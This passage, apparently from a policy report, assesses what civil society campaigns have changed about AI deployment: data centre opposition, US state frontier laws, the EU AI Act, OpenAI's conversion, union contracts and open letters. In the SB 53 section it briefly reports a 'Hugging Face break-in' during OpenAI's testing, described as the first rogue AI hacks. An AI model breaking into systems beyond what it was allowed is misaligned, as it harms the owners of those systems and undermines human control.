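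Palfrey therefore wants foundations to reject the idea of an arms race and pay for international cooperation. He points out that the G20 countries adopted shared AI principles in 2019, and that philanthropists and governments together created lasting institutions to deal with climate change. His examples show that countries can cooperate on research and principles, but they give less reason to expect a country to accept limits that would make it lose its lead. Foundations also won't stop governments from competing by no longer calling it a race.

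Grantees of the European AI & Society Fund say that the idea of AI as "inevitable progress" is among the biggest obstacles to winning legal protections. The fund worked with the philanthropic organisation Luminate and the Future Narratives Lab to examine how well European groups could challenge such beliefs, using interviews, roundtables and a survey. The groups were eager to try, but they lacked communications staff, and their short-term grants required quick, measurable results. Participants thought the greatest barrier was that they had described AI's harms without offering an alternative, which left people fatalistic and apathetic.

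That is the judgment of campaigners, not a measurement of public opinion. In the five American polls that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, so they do not seem indifferent. But a person can want AI to slow down and still think that nobody can slow it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* overlooks this difference when it infers from its polling that the industry has not persuaded the public that superintelligence is inevitable. In that polling, 69 per cent agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, but the question was about what should happen, not what people expected.

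A warning is less likely to make people give up if it comes with something specific they can do. Team Human at least proposes an international agreement, while the parents who campaigned in New York could ask for something their own mayor could grant.

### Joining present harms with catastrophe

Groups that work on discrimination, surveillance or jobs have often distrusted those that warn of human extinction. The two sides compete for donors and politicians' attention, and some of the former share the AI Now Institute's view that talk of extinction flatters the industry. Low's interviewees worried that companies could weaken the environmental movement by similarly dividing it, and favoured practical compromises over full agreement.

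The September moratorium call shows that the two camps can combine. Its signatories, who work on labour rights, racial justice, education and civil liberties, cite both an existential threat and harms that have already begun, such as fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs. The next day the Business and Human Rights Centre published an article titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, which is unusual language for a human rights organisation.

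A broader alliance backs the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the declaration, and supporters wrote it in workshops before ratifying it in New Orleans. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists backers who agree on little else, including the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration.

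Their common complaint is a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs. The word "race" is cleverly used here to set companies against the public instead of America against China, so going faster no longer looks patriotic. The 33 principles cover both kinds of concern. One would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Others would require companies to test chatbots for effects on suicidal users, label AI content, and accept liability for defects.

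None of the principles mentions energy, water or climate, or explicitly addresses racial or sexual discrimination, which are central concerns for many of the groups that signed the September call. The drafters may have left these subjects out to keep the support of both Bannon's followers and progressives, who would have disagreed about them. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported only the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement on workers' rights. The list of principles is also long enough that each signatory can emphasise the parts it likes. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, is among the signatories.

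Such an alliance is probably most useful when a legislature is voting on one of the shared demands, such as child safety or liability. It will be harder to hold together if politicians offer one side what it wants in exchange for dropping the other demands.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Companies, governments and campaigners all claim to speak for the public on how fast AI should develop. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes asking the public directly, through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In a 2023 *Fortune* article, Landemore and two colleagues had already suggested a global assembly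 on AI, citing the Conference on the Future of Europe, which brought together four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the essay on pace, set out a wider plan in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft within months. Next, participants would debate and correct the draft together online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft. If AI advanced too quickly for the last stage to be completed, the world would at least have the first draft.

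Parts of this have worked on a small scale. In 2022 Meta ran online discussions about bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with about 1,000 Americans to draw up principles, then trained a model on those principles. In some areas its answers were less biased than the standard model's. Landemore also advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to develop ways of consulting the public, and complains that the results fell far short of what the company could achieve. EPFL, a Swiss university, has published 20 proposals from a 2025 assembly of 40 people, who thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

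The first stage would depend on the companies, though the later assembly is supposed to be independent of them. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users do not represent humanity, and that AI models can hold more extreme values than the people whose opinions they summarise. She would have several models check one another, but a few laboratories would control them all. An outside body would need to own the questions and the raw answers for the result to be credible.

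*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes assemblies as well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which doesn't usually require diagnosing an urgent technical incident. On that view, an assembly could decide what chance of disaster would justify a delay, and evaluators could determine whether a particular model exceeded it. This division is sensible, but experts disagree so widely about the chance of disaster that whoever chose the evaluators might make much of the decision.

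Landemore does not expect an assembly's result to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which campaigners have cited for decades. An assembly would not solve verification or make any company stop, but it could make it harder for a government to say it is racing on the public's behalf, provided that campaigners also accept that the result may go against them. Well-informed citizens who weighed the promise of new medicines against the dangers might choose a faster pace than PauseAI would like.

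## What civil society campaigns have changed

A campaign has changed how AI is deployed if it led to something that would not otherwise have happened, and if the same activity did not continue at another company or in another town. Few campaigns can prove either. Many people and groups shape a law, and developers cancel projects for several reasons at once. Opponents of data centres come closest to proof because they object to a particular building, which the developer either builds or doesn't.

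### Data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) shows that 13 of the measures would have helped or endorsed developers, although CNBC described all 41 as restrictions. Voters rejected all 13 and approved 27 limits, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected the remaining measure, which would have required a review of certain developments. Nine of the 40 results that favoured limits are non-binding.

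Data Center Watch counts the projects that opponents have disrupted, including those they have only delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months, compared with 48 worth $156 billion in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

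Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, keeps a narrower list. It counted 16 data center projects stopped by opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Planned investment halted that quarter totaled $64 billion, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Developers had probably spent little of that money, because the Uptime Institute (2026) finds that protest usually ends a project while the developer is still buying land or seeking permission.

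*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) examines 46 projects that opposition stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Officials formally refused only seven, while developers withdrew 20 before a vote. Secrecy angered residents more consistently than anything else. In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google used a shell company to conceal its identity for nearly six months, until a resident's records request exposed it. Google withdrew its application minutes before the council's decisive vote, which allowed it to reapply after three months instead of a year. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed all four council members who had approved an Amazon data centre, and a court later ruled the data centre's permit illegal.

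The effect of protest is hard to separate from other causes. Gutierrez left out projects that failed for reasons such as a lack of grid connections, but a developer may have several reasons to leave. In one of the biggest victories, the developer QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia in July 2026, after what S&P Global describes as local protests and legal challenges. That victory depended on a clerical failure. The courts had voided the rezoning because the county published its notices at the wrong intervals and held the hearing too soon. Data Center Frontier's *When Buildability Breaks* notes that the judges did not reject data centres as such.

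Some of these projects have probably moved. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* says that long delays can push developers towards more favourable places. The counts do not record where developers went after their projects stopped. Fortune describes a blocked permit, from the industry's point of view, as "a routing problem, not a stop sign". Sometimes the developer does not have to move. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began there weeks later.

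The industry has kept growing. According to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, the capacity under construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, up by a quarter in a year. Fortune put the blocked projects at between 8 and 20 per cent of one year's capital spending by the largest companies, and the credit-rating agency Moody's thought chip shortages were a tighter constraint. But the losses are not trivial. Only 15 of Gutierrez's 46 projects disclosed their capacity, and those 15 alone came to about 8,200 megawatts, more than everything under construction in the main markets. Developers announce more than they build, so that figure overstates the loss. Even so, AI companies are short of computing power, and a year's delay at a large site probably deprives one of them of a year's use of it. Nobody has measured whether this has delayed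 any model.

If projects do move, they may move to poorer places. Gutierrez applied a federal test that flags communities in the top fifth of the country for environmental concern. Only four of the 46 projects were in places flagged for their share of people of colour, and two in places flagged for low incomes. One exception was Pittsylvania County, Virginia, where residents defeated a data centre with its own 3,500-megawatt gas plant. Environmental lawyers and the local NAACP helped them, and a Harvard study estimated the plant's health costs at $625 million. Most poor counties do not have such support. Gutierrez studied only successful campaigns, so we cannot tell from these figures how often poorer communities try and fail.

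Campaigners have had less success with whole states. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause in environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium the month before (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). Developers had already asked to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts to New York's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters, so the state may have given up more than the headline of Izaguirre (2026), *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, suggests. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it while conceding that a pause would be "appropriate", according to MultiState. Of the bills in 14 other states that S&P Global mentions, six had failed by July.

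### American state laws

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Lawfare. He then set up a group of experts, and a new bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations. The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth-safety organisations wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. He signed it in September 2025.

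SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, says it turns the companies' voluntary commitments into law so that they all face the same rules. When it took effect in January 2026, it therefore required little that careful companies had not already promised. Companies can now be punished for breaking their promises, but they may still rewrite their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons, so the law does not stop them from weakening their promises to pause, as several have done.

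*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept the public from seeing risk assessments of models used only inside a company. A state office receives summaries of those assessments in confidence. Keeping them from the public looks harmful in hindsight, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing.

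The law did not cover the break-in, and Wiener calls this omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An accident changed the company's position within weeks, after a year of campaigning by advocates had failed to change it.

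SB 53 has given watchdogs a legal basis for challenging AI companies. In September the Midas Project, a small non-profit, accused OpenAI of releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This remains an allegation. At the end of that month the state attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider investigation into the break-in (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Neither event shows that the law has delayed a release.

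New York weakened its RAISE Act more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped this rule, brought the text close to California's and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it has not yet changed any deployment. Illinois has since passed a frontier law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers cannot easily escape such laws by moving their offices, because they would still want customers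 in California and New York.

These laws would have had little effect if Congress had blocked them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Child-safety groups, unions, musicians and civil rights organisations campaigned against the ban. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors, who had an interest in protecting their own powers, also campaigned against it. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

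Opponents of the ban had to campaign again that autumn, when its supporters tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the main frontier AI bills before Congress a year later would leave stronger state laws in place. Civil society groups were one part of a very broad alliance, and the governors and attorneys general may have mattered more to Republican senators. But defeating the ban kept all later state AI laws possible, so it was probably the most valuable of these legislative victories.

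### The EU's AI Act and its delay

European digital rights groups began lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, when the European Commission proposed it. More than 100 organisations asked for bans on several kinds of surveillance and for stronger rights for people harmed by AI systems. The final law, passed in 2024, forbids social scoring, the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. These limits on use apply to every supplier's systems, so an employer cannot avoid them by changing vendors. The groups also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, but governments kept exceptions for the police.

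The campaigners had allies in the European Parliament, and the release of ChatGPT during the negotiations made people pay more attention. It is therefore hard to say which clauses the campaigners won by themselves.

Industry lobbying helped delay parts of the EU AI Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. More than 100 civil society groups objected, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The bans already in force stayed in place.

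Europeans have sometimes received AI products later than Americans, but usually because of other laws. Google kept Bard out of the EU until July 2023 while it answered questions from the Irish data protection regulator.

### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which later controlled a company that raised money from investors. In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the non-profit's control of the company. More than 60 Californian charities and community groups formed a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI and asked the state's attorney general to protect the non-profit's assets and transfer their full value to independent charities. Former employees and academics separately asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

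In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its non-profit would stay in control. That October the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model.

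OpenAI credited its change of plan partly to talks with the two attorneys general, who could have gone to court to block the conversion. Elon Musk was also suing to stop it. The coalition supplied arguments and public attention, but the attorneys general had the power to act. The coalition also got much less than it asked for, because no independent charity received the assets and nearly the same people sat on both boards.

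The campaign could affect deployment through the safety committee. OpenAI described its 2026 training pauses as company decisions, so they are not evidence that the committee has used its power. A delay at OpenAI could also send customers to competitors without such a committee.

### Film contracts and school boards

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, mainly over pay and staffing but also over AI. The studios had at first offered little more than annual meetings to discuss the technology. Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI cannot count as a writer, a studio cannot make a writer use it, and a studio that gives a writer AI-generated material must disclose that. Writers may use AI if the studio consents. These terms govern how studios deploy AI but leave them free to adopt it. They do not settle whether a studio may train a model on writers' scripts.

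The guild and the studios reached a new four-year agreement in April 2026, this time without a strike. Video game actors had won related protections in July 2025 after striking for nearly a year, including the right to refuse consent for digital copies of their voices and bodies.

The cause of the writers' terms is unusually clear, because the guild asked for them, stopped work and got them. Public sympathy helped, as did the actors' strike that began that July. But the contract binds only the companies that signed it, so a producer can still use AI freely on a non-union project or an online video. Nor does the contract guarantee writers work. The guild counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one, mostly because streaming companies had cut back.

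The New York City campaign against AI in classrooms also changed deployment directly, though it had a sympathetic mayor and won its moratorium only for younger pupils. Some of the use has surely moved to pupils' homes, but a nine-year-old whose teacher never assigns a chatbot probably has less reason to use one.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 letter, which also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. The laboratories did not pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

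The letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, tried a different approach in October 2025 with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. A poll released with the statement found that about two in three American adults agreed.

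| | March 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **What should stop** | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| **For how long** | At least six months | Until science and the public are satisfied |
| **Who would have to act** | Laboratories first, then governments | Not specified, though a prohibition needs governments |
| **Cost to a laboratory at the time** | Immediate | None until it approached superintelligence |
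| **Result** | No laboratory paused | No government had adopted the prohibition by early December 2026 |

The second statement was easier to sign because it did not require anyone to give up a current product. It was also harder to violate, so the lack of an obvious violation proves little. Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball complained that it did not explain how a prohibition would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

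Some evidence supports Alexander's view. The Pro-Human Declaration of March 2026 repeated the same two conditions almost exactly, and in September Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to outlaw superintelligence. But the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from laboratory staff came shortly before the bill and probably mattered more in Congress. The earlier letter also helped put the dangers of AI on the political agenda, when ChatGPT was doing the same. Both letters changed what politicians could propose without seeming eccentric, but neither can be shown to have delayed a model.

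### Public concern and political priority

The five polls mentioned earlier found that most Americans want AI to slow down. Opposition to data centres is at least as strong. In a Gallup survey cited by Fortune, 71 per cent would oppose a data centre in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

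People can agree with a pollster about AI's pace without caring about it as much as prices or health care. Politicians need to know whether an issue will change votes. Many people would apparently change their votes over data centres, and their reasons seem to be local. The Uptime Institute cites a Politico poll in which support for a new local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links November's results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to years of work by Black environmental organisers. People who vote against a data centre because of its noise or electricity use may not object to AI itself.

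In *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, Levy (2026) of the Associated Press described opposition to data centres as snowballing and said that Trump had come to the industry's defence. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his campaign and won a Senate seat from the Republican he called "the face of data centers". Democrats also gained 262 state legislative seats, so Brown might have won on other issues. A ballot measure is better evidence of voters' views because they vote on a single issue. Voters have not had a comparable chance to decide how fast companies may develop frontier models, and it is uncertain whether they would turn out for that as they did for water and electricity.

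### Two victories that CIVICUS overstates

CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* credits campaigners with two international successes. It says they were "successful in advocating for a ban on fully autonomous weapons" at the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and that in Brazil they secured support for a stronger law in place of a weak one companies preferred. It cites an interview on CIVICUS's own website for the first claim and no source for the second.

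The convention had adopted no such ban when CIVICUS made the claim in 2026, so "successful in advocating" is true only if it means that many governments now agree with the campaigners. The convention's expert group was still discussing what an agreement might contain, and because it works by consensus, a single military power can block one. Campaigners did help put the subject on the convention's agenda in 2013 and build support elsewhere. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks on autonomous weapons, but its resolutions do not bind states.

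The claim about Brazil is more accurate. The Chamber of Deputies passed a short, permissive bill in 2021. After civil society groups and lawyers objected, the Senate asked a commission of jurists for an alternative, and in December 2024 it approved a much stronger bill based on the commission's work. Before approving it, senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems, as technology companies wanted. The bill still needed the Chamber's approval to become law.

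### What the industry spends

Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own political funds. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In Brussels, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that technology companies spend €151 million a year on lobbying, only part of which concerns AI.

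Some industry money supports regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards. Such funding helps campaigners, but it carries the same risk to their independence as the companies' gifts to charities.

Companies can also burden critics with legal demands. During its litigation with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Whatever the reason for a subpoena, an organisation with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer to respond to it.

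Industry spending has not reliably defeated popular campaigns. The industry lost the 2025 Senate vote and almost every data-centre vote in 2026. It did better on provisions that few voters follow, such as the size of a fine or the date a rule takes effect. Government Technology describes a "massive outpouring of late-session lobbying dollars" around SB 53, with Meta and OpenAI among the bill's loudest opponents. The bill still passed, in a weaker form. Nobody can say how much the spending weakened it, because Newsom had already vetoed one bill for being too broad and SB 53's supporters had reason to compromise.

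### Effects by lever

| Lever | Whether AI is deployed | When | Where | How | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to data centres | No visible effect overall | Delays at many sites, with an unknown effect on models | Clear effect on which towns have the buildings | Some developers revise their plans | Strong for single sites, weak for AI as a whole |
| State frontier laws | None | None shown | None shown | Published frameworks and incident reports in California | Strong for disclosure, weak for safer releases |
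| Defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws | None directly | None directly | Lets states set different rules | Keeps state safeguards enforceable | Strong for the result, moderate for civil society's share in it |
| EU AI Act | Forbids a few uses | High-risk rules postponed | Applies across the EU | Limits on surveillance and emotion recognition | Strong for the legal text, moderate for campaigners' influence |
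| Challenge to OpenAI's conversion | None shown | A committee can delay a release | None | Non-profit keeps formal control | Moderate for the structure, none yet for deployment |
| Union contracts | Studios may still use AI | Little effect | Only at companies that signed | Disclosure, consent and credit for people | Strong within the contracts |
| School campaigns | Halts most classroom use for younger pupils | For one school year | New York City's public schools | Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons | Strong for the policy, weak for use at home |
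| Open letters | None | No pause in 2023 | None | None directly | Weak, with some influence on later proposals |
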